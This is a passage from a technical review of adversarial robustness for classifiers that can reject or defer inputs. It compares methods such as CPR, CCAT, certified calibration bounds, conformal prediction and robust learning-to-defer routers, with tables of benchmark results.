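Many earlier tests did not penalize models for rejecting altered images, so their scores did not reflect needless rejections like those an attacker can cause in a model trained with CCAT. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign and needs a person to step in.

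They therefore let the cost of a rejection depend on the size of the change. Rejecting a clean or barely altered image costs as much as a mistake, because the system should have classified it. Rejecting a heavily altered image costs less, since a correct answer may be out of reach. For a change of size s and an attack limit ε, they use two kinds of cost:

step cost = 1 if s ≤ α₀ε, and 0 otherwise

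ramp cost = (1 − s/ε)^k

With a limit of 8 levels and k = 2, the loss for rejecting an image is 1 if the image is clean, 0.56 if it was altered by 2 levels, and 0.25 if it was altered by 4 levels. For each image, the attacker causes the largest loss possible, which is either 1 for an accepted wrong answer or the loss for a rejection. The total robust loss is the average of these losses over all images.

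ATRO's training objective adds a penalty c for every rejection, although Chen and colleagues list it among the methods that don't penalize rejecting altered inputs. The penalty is the same for slight and heavy changes, so rejecting a barely altered image still isn't penalized more than rejecting a heavily altered one.

Results on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, show how much the cost matters. Chen and colleagues trained networks against changes of up to 0.3 in pixel values that range from 0 to 1, then attacked them with changes of up to 0.4. The table gives the total robust loss, where lower is better.

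| Method | Rejecting altered images is free | Full cost up to a change of 0.02 | Ramp cost, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training with a threshold | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CCAT | 0.245 | 0.994 | 0.955 |
| Plain adversarial training with CPR | 0.096 | 0.097 | 0.187 |

CCAT appears far stronger than a plain threshold when rejections aren't penalized, but it loses almost all of that advantage when rejecting a slightly changed image counts as a failure. Although CCAT rejects only 1.8% of clean images, an attacker can make it reject 99.3% of the test images with changes of 0.02 or less. CPR's loss hardly changes when these rejections count as failures, because such small changes seldom make it reject an image.

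### Attacks on the whole rule

Chen and colleagues designed attacks to cause both kinds of failure in CPR. To get a wrong answer accepted, the attacker looks for an altered image where some wrong class has a high probability both before and after CPR's search. To cause a needless rejection, the attacker either lowers the network's confidence or looks for an image whose label the search will change.

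CPR's search has no simple gradient, so the attacks run the full search when computing the output but treat it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. Each attack uses 200 steps, several step sizes and several starting points. An image counts as broken if any attack succeeds.

Attacking the whole rule lowered robust accuracy clearly more than AutoAttack did. For plain adversarial training with CPR on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy with free rejection was 60.7% under AutoAttack, 57.4% under the attack on both stages, and 56.7% under the full collection of attacks.

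CCAT did even worse against stronger attacks. The PGD attack that *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* used for its evaluation left 43.7% on Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, while Chen and colleagues' own attack, which tries each wrong class separately, left 27.7%. The original tests therefore overstated CCAT's robustness.

The next table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 under the full attacks.

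| Method | Clean images rejected | Accuracy on accepted clean images | Robust accuracy with free rejection, 8 levels | The same, 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AT, no rejection | 0% | 84.8% | 47.6% | 10.8% |
| Plain AT, plain threshold | 13.0% | 90.6% | 50.0% | 10.5% |
| Rectified rejection | 12.1% | 89.4% | 48.8% | 11.3% |
| CCAT | 9.1% | 93.2% | 27.7% | 8.8% |
| Plain AT, CPR | 9.6% | 89.1% | 56.7% | 17.1% |
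| TRADES, plain threshold | 9.6% | 86.6% | 50.0% | 15.1% |
| TRADES, CPR | 9.6% | 86.3% | 57.1% | 21.9% |

CPR beats the plain threshold by about seven points on the same base network, at both attack sizes. It has no advantage on clean images. The figures imply that, after plain adversarial training, the threshold rejects 46% of mistakes and 7% of correct answers, while CPR rejects 35% and 5%.

The size of the gain fits the explanation based on distance. Without rejection, the plainly trained network loses about 4.6 points of accuracy for each colour level the attacker gains, so taking 1.4 levels away from the attacker should add about 6.5 points. CPR adds 6.3 points at 16 levels and 9.1 points at 8 levels. The larger gain at 8 levels may mean that the attacks missed some vulnerable images, or only that accuracy doesn't fall at a constant rate.

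Chen and colleagues report that CPR achieves a relative reduction of at least 7.3% in total robust loss on CIFAR-10. This minimum comes from the attack with changes of up to 16 levels, twice the training limit. With the ramp cost and k = 2, the loss there is 0.787 for CPR and 0.849 for the best competing method, so both systems still fail on most images. At 8 levels, the training limit, the reduction is at least 12.8%, and the loss with the same ramp cost falls from 0.503 to 0.438. The 7.3% minimum applies only to the costs in the paper's main comparison. With a ramp cost that falls in a straight line (k = 1), the reduction at 16 levels is 5.8%.

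If every rejection is as bad as a mistake, CPR is worse than having no reject rule. Its robust accuracy after plain adversarial training is then at most 44.4%, compared with 47.6% for the same network without rejection. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that CPR stops being worthwhile when rejecting an altered image, whatever the size of the change, is about three quarters as bad as a mistake. CPR is also slow, because every image needs ten extra forward and backward passes through the network.

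### A separate verifier

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) leaves an ordinary classifier unchanged and trains a copy of it as a verifier. The training attack creates images that make the classifier choose a particular wrong class and also push the verifier away from the right one. The verifier learns to recover the original label. In use, the classifier gives the answer, and the confidence score is the probability that the verifier assigns to that answer. Each class has its own threshold, set to reject about 5% of clean images.

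Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked each rule by targeting its own score, changing the images by up to 8 levels. They kept only the altered images that fooled the classifier and measured the share that each rule accepted. On CIFAR-10, a plain threshold on the ordinary classifier's confidence accepted 99.4% of them, and the verifier accepted 57.2%.

Nearly all of this improvement comes from training the verifier on attacked images. In one test without that training, the system accepted 99.8% of the attacked images instead of 53.8%. The method's other new element makes the training images resemble the wrong class inside the network. It raises the verifier's accuracy on clean images but weakens the defence. Removing it lowers the share of attacked images accepted on CIFAR-10 from 57.2% to 51.1%. The protection also depends on the type of attack. When attacks were limited by the Euclidean size of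 the change instead, the verifier accepted 95.6% of the attacked images on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN, but 37.6% on STL-10, another set of photographs.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far applied the plain threshold to a network without adversarial training, where confidence was already known to be useless under attack. They didn't test ATRO, rectified rejection, CPR or a threshold on a robust network. The results of Chen and colleagues allow only a loose comparison. With a plain threshold on a robust network, their attacker succeeded on at most 50% of the images. That attacker could try every wrong class, while each attack on the verifier had to produce one assigned class. The verifier therefore has no demonstrated security advantage over a plain threshold on a robust network. Its benefit is on clean images, where the system keeps the ordinary classifier's accuracy of about 93% before rejection, compared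 with 85% for Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained network.

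## How much can rejection help, and what can be guaranteed?

CPR beat a plain threshold by about seven points, but the attacker still defeated it on more than four images in ten. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that no system with a reject option can withstand changes more than twice as large as the best possible classifier can, however slow that classifier is. Other researchers have looked for guarantees on confidence scores under attack, but those guarantees weaken quickly as the attack grows or require the designer to know the attack in advance.

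### Rejection at most doubles the distance

Suppose that a system with a reject option labels a clean image correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance r. This is the condition behind robust accuracy with free rejection. Tramèr shows how to turn such a system into an ordinary classifier, with no reject option, that labels every version within r/2 correctly:

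1. Run the system on the input. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within r/2 of the input for something the system accepts, and output the label it gives there.
3. If the search finds nothing, guess.

To see why this works, suppose z is an altered version of a clean image x, at most r/2 away from it. If the system accepts z, the label is correct because z is within r of x. If the system rejects z, the search must find an accepted image w within r/2 of z, because x itself is one. Since w is at most r/2 from z and z is at most r/2 from x, w is at most r from x. The system accepts w, so it must label w correctly.

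The argument applies to each image separately, so a system that succeeds on 90% of images at distance r gives a classifier that succeeds on at least 90% at distance r/2, with no loss of clean accuracy.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. Suppose a sender transmits either 000 or 111. If noise flips one or two digits, the receiver gets something that is neither message and knows an error has occurred. But the receiver can correct only one flipped digit, by choosing the nearer message, because after two flips the nearer message is the wrong one. In Tramèr's comparison, the clean image is the message and the altered image is its noisy copy. Rejecting means detecting an error and classifying means correcting it, so classification works over half the distance.

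The converse also holds. A classifier that is robust within r/2 can be turned into a system that answers only if every input within r/2 gets the same label. If this system accepted a wrong label for some z within r of x, every point within r/2 of z would have that wrong label, including the midpoint between x and z. But the midpoint is also within r/2 of x, where the classifier is always right, so the system can't accept a wrong label within r of x.

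This second construction loses clean accuracy because it rejects every clean image within r/2 of a boundary between classes. Its guaranteed clean accuracy is only the classifier's robust accuracy at r/2.

CPR is a milder form of the same construction. Against changes of up to 8 colour levels, the full version would search within 4 levels of each input, while CPR searches within 1.4. The plainly trained network that Chen and colleagues used loses about 4.6 points of accuracy per level, so it should be robust at 4 levels on about 66% of images. A perfect search of 4 levels would raise robust accuracy with free rejection from 56.7% to about 66%, but the system would answer about 66% of clean images correctly, compared with about 80% for CPR.

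### Checking published claims

The theorem can be used to check quickly whether a claim is plausible. Tramèr imagines a defence that is allowed to reject altered images and has 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8/255 (8 colour levels). This would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, when the best known figure was about 79%. The claim can still sound modest because many researchers regard detection as the easier task.

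Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors of adversarial examples. For 12 of them, the published results implied a classifier more robust than any then known. The results for one CIFAR-10 detector implied 75% robust accuracy against changes of Euclidean size 1.45, while the best known classifier had 30%. Tramèr describes all 12 as far beyond the state of the art, but two exceeded it only slightly (43% compared with 36%, and 7% compared with 5%).

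Many of the papers did not report robust accuracy, so Tramèr estimated it by subtracting three error rates from 100%. For another CIFAR-10 detector, the rates were 5% for misclassified clean images, 20% for clean images wrongly flagged and 19% for missed attacks. This implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%, compared with 10% for the best classifier at half the distance. The method may count some images twice, so the robust accuracy the papers imply could be even higher.

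Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, not attacks designed to defeat them. The theorem doesn't prove the claims false, because a detector might contain a real breakthrough, but stronger attacks later broke several of the 14.

Certified defences, whose robust accuracy is mathematically proven, fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier Tramèr considered had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255. CPR is also consistent with the theorem. Its best result of 57.1% at 8/255 implies a classifier with 57.1% at 4/255, well below what classifiers had already achieved.

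The robust accuracy to compare against has risen since 2022. RobustBench lists 73.71% as the best known robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, for a network with 93.68% clean accuracy, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks that network first. Linear interpolation between the two figures gives about 84% at 4/255, so a claim of 90% with rejection at 8/255 would still be surprising. A claim above 73.71% with rejection at 16/255 would imply a new record without rejection at 8/255.

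The record comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They predict that robust accuracy at 8/255 will level off near 90% as networks and datasets grow. In a small test, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because some no longer looked like their original class. If 90% is the limit for classifiers at 8/255, it is also the limit for systems with a reject option at 16/255.

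### What the theorem leaves open

The classifier in the proof may be far too slow to run, because step 2 searches exhaustively around the input. The theorem therefore leaves open that a reject rule could be fast where no equally robust classifier is. Tramèr doubts that this matters much, because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. The work of Bartoldson and colleagues partly supports this view. More computing power helped them set the record, but they estimate that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 specialised chips. However, that estimate is for training, while Tramèr's classifier needs its extra computation each time it classifies an input.

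The theorem also counts every rejected clean image as an error, so it barely constrains systems with low coverage. A system with 80% coverage and 1% selective risk answers 79.2% of clean images correctly. Even if no attack caused it to accept a wrong answer, its robust accuracy with free rejection would be 79.2%, from which the theorem implies nothing remarkable about classifiers at 4/255. A designer may therefore achieve very low selective risk under attack by giving up coverage. The theorem counts rejected altered images as successes, but Chen and colleagues showed how much a ranking of methods can depend on that choice.

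Finally, the proof needs a distance for which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Some attacks have no such distance. An adversarial patch, such as a sticker on a road sign, can change one small area of an image in any way. If an attacker adds one patch in the top left corner and then another in the bottom right, each step adds a single small patch, but no single small patch turns the original image into the result, so the proof fails.

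### Certified limits on confidence

Tramèr's theorem concerns labels. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) asked what can be guaranteed about the scores. They attacked the scores of ordinary and adversarially trained networks without changing any label, using four attacks that raise or lower the probability of the predicted or correct class. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 colour levels for CIFAR-10 and 2 for ImageNet. The table gives the calibration error (a version of ECE with groups of equal size) before and after the most harmful attack.

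| Network | No attack | Most harmful attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 3.1% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 20.7% | 25.6% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 3.7% | 47.2% |
| ImageNet, robust | 9.0% | 13.5% |

The attacks harm the calibration of the robust networks much less, though the robust CIFAR-10 network is worse calibrated before the attack than the ordinary one is after it. For both robust networks, the most harmful attack lowers the score of the predicted class, which worsens their under-confidence. The attack that raises this score lowers their calibration error, to 11.9% on CIFAR-10 and 0.9% on ImageNet.

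Emde and colleagues use randomised smoothing to cover every attack within a limit, not only the four they tried. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image (100,000 in their main tests) and combines the network's answers. Existing theorems then guarantee, with high probability, that no change below a certain Euclidean size can alter the label, and that the confidence score stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit u.

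From these ranges, they derive the worst possible Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome (1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one). The attacker can't change the labels, so the worst case puts every correct prediction at its lower limit and every wrong one at its upper limit:

worst Brier score = (1/N) × ( Σ over correct predictions of (1 − l)² + Σ over wrong predictions of u² )

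For example, if a score can range from 0.7 to 0.9, the prediction contributes at most 0.09 to the sum if it is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. The bound is tight, so no smaller bound holds for the same ranges.

The worst calibration error is harder to find than the worst Brier score because errors within a group can cancel. Suppose two predictions, one correct and one wrong, can each have a confidence score between 0.61 and 0.69, a range that falls within one group. The Brier score is worst when the correct prediction scores 0.61 and the wrong one scores 0.69. Their average confidence is then 0.65 and their accuracy is 0.5, a gap of 0.15. If both score 0.69, the gap is 0.19.

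Emde and colleagues therefore search for the most harmful combination of scores and groups by solving a mixed-integer program. They can solve it only approximately, so the true maximum error may be higher than the largest they find, and the result isn't a strict guarantee.

The next table gives the lowest value of each bound on CIFAR-10 among the networks with nearly the best certified accuracy. It lists results for adversarial training first, then for a new method that trains on attacks against calibration.

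| Euclidean size of change | Certified accuracy | Calibration error, adversarial training | Calibration error, new method | Brier score, adversarial training | Brier score, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% | 8.7% | 8.1% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% | 28.9% | 19.4% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% | 36.3% | 24.9% |

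The bounds are useful only for very small changes. At a limit of 0.5, which is common in tests on CIFAR-10, the calibration error could be 41% even with the new training. A Brier score of 25% is no better than giving every prediction a confidence score of 0.5. The new method helps with the larger changes but has only a marginal effect on ImageNet. The calculation also leaves out images whose labels the smoothed network can't certify for changes of the given size.

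The Brier bound strictly limits calibration error, which can never exceed the square root of the Brier score. At size 0.5, the Brier bound for adversarial training is 28.9%, so that network's calibration error is at most 54%. The search found calibration errors of at least 49% for every network in that comparison, so it missed the true worst case for this one by at most about 5 percentage points.

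A designer could use the same ranges to bound selective risk, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Emde and colleagues bound calibration instead, which matters less to a reject rule. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and every label is certified. An attacker can get a wrong answer accepted only if the upper limit on its confidence is at least 0.8, and can't force the rejection of a correct answer whose lower limit is at least 0.8. If 40 wrong answers meet the first condition and 600 correct ones meet the second, the selective risk on those inputs can't exceed 40/640, or 6.25%.

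### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The designer records the probability that the network gives to the correct class on, say, 1,000 held-out examples. If about 90% of these values are at least 0.3, the set for a new input includes every class with a probability of 0.3 or more. An image with 0.55 for ship and 0.35 for truck gets the set {ship, truck}. A small correction for the sample size makes the guarantee exact for any network, provided that new inputs are exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that their order carries no information. Researchers call the share of sets that contain the correct label "coverage", but "inclusion rate" is a clearer name because it can't be confused with the share of inputs answered.

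A system can answer only when the prediction set contains one label and reject all other inputs, but the guarantee then doesn't limit selective risk. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 inputs get a single label and 80 of those labels are wrong, while only 20 of the other 500 sets miss the correct label. The sets include the correct label for 90% of all inputs, as guaranteed, but 16% of the accepted answers are wrong.

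An attacker breaks the guarantee by pushing the probability of the correct class below 0.3. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that altered inputs are no longer exchangeable with clean held-out examples. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) shows that the rate at which ordinary prediction sets include the correct class collapses under PGD on CIFAR-10. An attacker can also tamper with the held-out examples, and *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) covers that threat too.

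One remedy is to attack the held-out examples in the same way. This restores the guarantee but can make the sets useless, as Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) found in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*. On clean images, an ordinary network's sets contained an average of 1.03 classes for CIFAR-10 and 2.39 for CIFAR-100. Under PGD with changes of up to 8 levels, they contained almost all of the 10 or 100 classes. Robust networks gave much smaller sets. The table shows their average size under AutoAttack with a target of 90%. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified examples. Caltech-256 contains photographs of objects, and CUB-200 photographs of birds.

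| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 2.54 | 14.29 | 23.73 | 17.75 |
| TRADES | 2.49 | 12.22 | 22.82 | 22.29 |
| MART | 3.07 | 15.26 | 28.89 | 25.01 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that TRADES and MART often enlarge the sets even though they improve robust accuracy. The table supports this for MART, but TRADES has smaller sets than plain adversarial training on three of the four datasets.

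The choice of attack matters more, and AutoAttack is again a milder test of uncertainty than PGD. On CIFAR-100, the prediction sets from plain adversarial training contain an average of 14.3 classes under AutoAttack, but 23.8 under both 100-step PGD and an attack that directly maximises entropy.

Liu and colleagues made the prediction sets smaller by penalising high entropy during training and giving more weight to images whose correct class ranks near the top but not first. On CIFAR-100, the weighting alone lowered the average set size under AutoAttack from 14.3 to 11.6 classes, but it also reduced ordinary accuracy somewhat.

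Their tests assume that the designer knows the attack. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) studied what happens when the attack's strength is unknown. Attacking the held-out examples more strongly lowers the probability a class needs to enter the set, so the sets grow and the inclusion rate rises. With a suitable strength, the rate stayed between 88% and 92% over a range of later attacks. In theory, a stronger attack on the held-out examples should shift this range of attacks without widening it, but in the experiments it also widened. Qian and Xing used a simple one-step attack throughout, so a better attack of the same size could still push the inclusion rate below 88%.

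They also found smaller sets after adversarial training, and attribute this to higher entropy in the network's outputs. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' results, since they made the sets smaller by lowering the entropy.

Certified methods give guarantees that hold for every allowed attack. Suppose that no allowed change can move a class probability by more than 0.1. If the correct class has a probability of at least 0.3 on 90% of clean inputs, it keeps at least 0.2 on those inputs under any allowed attack. Sets that include every class with a probability of at least 0.2 therefore still contain the correct class at least 90% of the time, but they are larger. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) gets such limits by using networks whose output can change only at a bounded rate. It also bounds how far the inclusion rate of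 ordinary sets can fall under attack. In the example, ordinary sets include every class with a probability of at least 0.3, so the correct class stays in the set whenever its clean probability is at least 0.4.

An extension called conformal risk control comes closer to what a reject rule needs. It limits the average of any loss that never rises as the rule becomes more cautious. One such loss is 1 when the system accepts a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, so the method could limit the share of all inputs that are accepted and answered wrongly, which is the quantity AUGRC averages. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* notes that under attack, the designer would need the worst-case loss for every held-out example, which is itself a certification problem.

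### When an attacker can insert any input

Tramèr's theorem and the certified methods all assume a limit on the size of the attacker's changes. Two theoretical papers from 2026 drop this assumption. In their setting, a system receives a stream of T inputs. Some come independently from a fixed "clean" distribution, and an attacker chooses the others freely. The system predicts one of two labels or abstains, and then learns the correct label but not whether the attacker chose the input. Every wrong prediction counts as an error, but an abstention counts only if the input was clean.

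Abstention makes a large difference when an attacker can choose the inputs. Suppose inputs are points on a line, and the correct label is "positive" above an unknown cut-off. An attacker can keep choosing points from the middle of the interval where the cut-off might lie, and a system that must answer may be wrong every time. A system that can abstain declines these points without penalty. The difficulty is to avoid declining too many clean inputs as well.

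The results depend on the VC dimension d of the class of labelling rules. This is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For cut-offs on a line, d is 1. The table shows how the total number of wrong predictions and wrong abstentions grows with T. The last column ignores constants and smaller factors.

| Setting | Growth | With T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean distribution known | d² log T | 14 (for d = 1) |
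| Distribution unknown, d = 1 | √T | 1,000 |
| Distribution unknown, straight boundaries in a plane | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Distribution unknown, any finite d, attacker plans in advance | d² T^(3/4) | 32,000 × d² |

The first result comes from earlier work by Goel and colleagues. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that the jump from the first row to the second is unavoidable for some classes with d = 1.

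Their argument divides a million rounds into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. Each block draws its inputs from a different set of about 1,000, only one of which is positive. One block contains the clean inputs, and the attacker imitates its pattern in the others, so the system can't identify the clean block. If the system abstains, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the input was clean and the abstention counts as an error. If it predicts "negative", it has a similar chance of being wrong until the positive input has appeared. Either choice leads to hundreds of errors over the whole stream. A system given the clean distribution could identify the clean block and abstain in all the others without penalty.

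Edelman and Goel also proved the bound for straight boundaries. Their system answers only when a mistake would rule out enough of the remaining possibilities, which limits how many mistakes it can make.

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, proved the last bound in the table and showed that a designer can trade mistakes for wrong abstentions. For any α between 0 and 1/3, their algorithm makes at most about T^(3α) mistakes and d² T^(1−α) wrong abstentions. The table uses α = 1/4. With α = 0.1, d = 1 and a million rounds, the formulas give about 60 mistakes but 250,000 wrong abstentions. Some such trade-off is unavoidable, because for any α between 0 and 1, some attacker forces at least T^α/32 mistakes or T^(1−α)/2 wrong abstentions on average.

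Deployed networks differ greatly from this setting. The theory assumes that a rule from a known class correctly labels every input, including the attacker's, but real labels are often ambiguous or wrong. The system also keeps learning from each label it receives, whereas a deployed network is usually fixed. Yu and Blanchard do cover the case where the system receives a label only after answering, as in the lending example.

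The bounds are also too weak for large models. With d = 1,000, the factor d² alone is a million, so for a stream of a million inputs, the limit on wrong abstentions exceeds the number of inputs. If the attacker can react to the system's answers, Yu and Blanchard's guarantee covers only classes with extra structure, such as linear classifiers. It is an open question whether the guarantee extends to every class with a finite VC dimension.

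## What happens when rejected cases go to a person or another model?

A rejected case still needs an answer, and the person or model that provides it can be wrong or overloaded. Learning-to-defer systems choose who should answer each case, but an attacker can manipulate that choice. Robust training limits the damage, though in one test the system under attack did worse than its own model would have done alone. Lower confidence scores can also send reviewers more cases than they can handle, and a dishonest operator can lower the scores deliberately.

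### Choosing who should answer

A plain threshold considers only the model's confidence, so it rejects a doubtful case even if the reviewer would do no better. Learning to defer also considers how likely each expert is to be right. An expert can be a person or another model. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, define the cost of consulting an expert as the expected loss from the expert's answer plus a fee. If every wrong answer has a loss of 1, the cost of sending input x to expert j is

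cost_j(x) = P(expert j is wrong on x) + β_j

Here β_j is the expert's fee. A router sends each input to the model itself or to an expert, whichever has the lowest expected cost. The model usually has no fee. If the lowest expected cost among the experts were the same number d for every input, the router would be following Chow's rule.

The invented example below has a generalist with a fee of 0.02 and a specialist with a fee of 0.10.

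| Input | Cost of model | Cost of generalist | Cost of specialist | Plain threshold of 0.8 | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred scan | 0.30 | 0.35 + 0.02 = 0.37 | 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35 | Rejects | Model answers |
| Routine scan | 0.15 | 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 | 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11 | Accepts | Generalist answers |
| Rare disease | 0.40 | 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32 | 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 | Rejects | Specialist answers |

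The threshold works poorly on the first two scans. It rejects the blurred one, although no one would improve on the model by enough to justify the price, and it keeps the routine one, although sending it to the generalist would cost less overall.

In a two-stage system, the model and the experts are fixed, and the designer trains only the router. In a one-stage system, the model learns to predict and to defer at the same time.

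### Attacks that send cases to the wrong expert

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, attacked the router. It gives each option a score and picks the highest. Its training loss is

Σ_j τ_j × ℓ(r, x, j)

Here ℓ(r, x, j) is small when router r scores option j clearly above the others, and τ_j is the total cost of all the other options. If the model is right and two experts are wrong, the costs are 0, 1 and 1. The weights τ_j are 2, 1 and 1, so training pushes the router most strongly towards the model.

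In an untargeted attack, the attacker searches for a small change to the input that maximizes this loss. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimizes ℓ(r, x, t) for a chosen expert t, who might be weak or might earn a fee for every case and share the money with the attacker.

In the main experiment, on CIFAR-100, the model was 61.0% accurate. Three simulated experts were each right 94% of the time on their own categories and guessed on the rest. They covered 58, 47 and 5 of the 100 categories, which gave them overall accuracies of 53.9%, 45.1% and 5.8%.

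An ordinary router raised the system's accuracy to 72.8%. The untargeted attack, which could change each colour value by up to 8 levels, lowered it to 17.2%. Choosing among the four options at random would have given about 41%. When the attack targeted the first and second experts, accuracy was 54.4% and 45.4% respectively, almost exactly each expert's own accuracy, which suggests nearly every image went to the targeted expert. Targeting the weakest expert lowered accuracy to 13.4%.

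The experiment measures only the damage from bad routing, because it assumes that the attack doesn't affect the model's or the experts' answers. In practice, the altered image would often reach the model too and might change the label the model gives it.

### Training the router to resist

Montreuil and colleagues' defence is SARD, short for "smooth adversarial regularized deferral". It replaces ℓ(r, x, j) in the training loss with

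ℓ(r/ρ, x, j) + ν × maximum over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of ‖g_j(x′) − g_j(x)‖

The term g_j(x) lists the gaps between option j's score and every other option's score. The first part trains the router to choose well on clean inputs, with its scores divided by a constant ρ. The second part penalises the largest change in the gaps that an attacker can cause, and ν sets the size of this penalty. If the gaps hardly change, an attack can't easily change which option has the highest score.

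The table compares SARD with ordinary routers on three tasks. The second task is predicting house prices in California, and the third is finding objects in photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset. The targeted columns give the result for the expert whose selection did the most harm.

| Task and measure | Model alone | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: untargeted | Ordinary: targeted | SARD: clean | SARD: untargeted | SARD: targeted |
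|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 61.0% | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% | 67.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| House prices, error (lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Pascal VOC, precision score | 39.5 | 44.4 | 9.7 | 17.4 | 43.9 | 39.0 | 39.5 |

SARD does far better than the ordinary router under every attack in the table. But Montreuil and colleagues don't compare it with the model alone, and that comparison is less favorable. On clean CIFAR-100 images, deferral adds 11.8 points of accuracy with the ordinary router but only 6.0 with SARD. Under the untargeted attack, SARD is 11 points less accurate than the model alone. On Pascal VOC, SARD keeps most of the benefit of deferral on clean images but does only about as well as the model alone under attack. House prices are the only task where deferral is clearly worthwhile both on clean inputs and under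 attack.

SARD also comes with a theoretical guarantee that limits the gap between the worst-case deferral loss and its lowest achievable value. If the model's expected loss is at most a above its minimum and the router's training loss is at most b above its own, then with the usual logarithmic loss this gap is at most a + 0.69b. With a = 0.02 and b = 0.10, the bound is 0.089. The guarantee assumes that the designer can choose from a very flexible family of routers and models.

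The loss under attack may still be large, because even the best achievable router might do badly. The bound also applies to a training loss that is difficult to minimise. SARD instead minimises a smoother loss that is never lower than the original. The lowest value of this smoother loss may be well above that of the original, so even perfect training with SARD can leave a gap.

### Learning prediction and deferral together

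*Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to one-stage systems. For classification, a single network scores each class and each expert, and the highest score determines whether the system predicts a class or defers to an expert. A small change to an image can therefore produce a wrong label, prevent a useful deferral or cause a needless one.

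Their robust training loss starts from the total cost of every outcome that an attacker could bring about. This total is never lower than the cost of a single attack, but minimising it can favour the wrong system. Suppose an attacker can push an input to either of two experts, each with a cost of 0.2. The total is 0.4, but the attack can only result in a cost of 0.2. A system that always chose a third expert with a cost of 0.3 would have a lower total but do worse under attack. The method's guarantee applies to the total, so it doesn't ensure the best result against a real attacker.

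Montreuil and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, skin images from DermaMNIST, and two numerical datasets, one about crime and one about insurance customers.

| Dataset and measure | Training | Clean | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | Ordinary | 82.7% | 27.5% | 19.8% |
| | Robust | 75.6% | 52.0% | 68.7% |
| DermaMNIST, accuracy | Ordinary | 83.4% | 30.8% | 27.1% |
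| | Robust | 81.8% | 71.1% | 80.7% |
| Crime, error (lower is better) | Ordinary | 9.96 | 18.08 | 56.74 |
| | Robust | 12.09 | 12.13 | 19.67 |
| Insurance, error (lower is better) | Ordinary | 7.02 | 11.61 | 8.31 |
| | Robust | 7.39 | 7.41 | 7.40 |

Performance on clean inputs gets slightly worse for skin images and insurance, while CIFAR-10 accuracy falls by seven points. On the crime data, the error on clean inputs rises by 21%, although the paper describes the two methods as comparable there.

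Montreuil and colleagues compared their method only with ordinary training. They didn't adapt standard adversarial training to a network that can also choose experts, so it is unclear how much of the improvement requires their special loss.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because it runs a separate attack for every class and every expert. With ten classes, three experts and ten attack steps, each training example requires 1 + 13 × 10 = 131 forward and backward passes through the network, compared with about 11 for plain adversarial training with ten steps.

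### When reviewers can't keep up

A fixed penalty for each consultation doesn't limit how many cases an expert receives. Neither robustness study tests such a limit, although the two-stage paper warns that attackers could overload experts.

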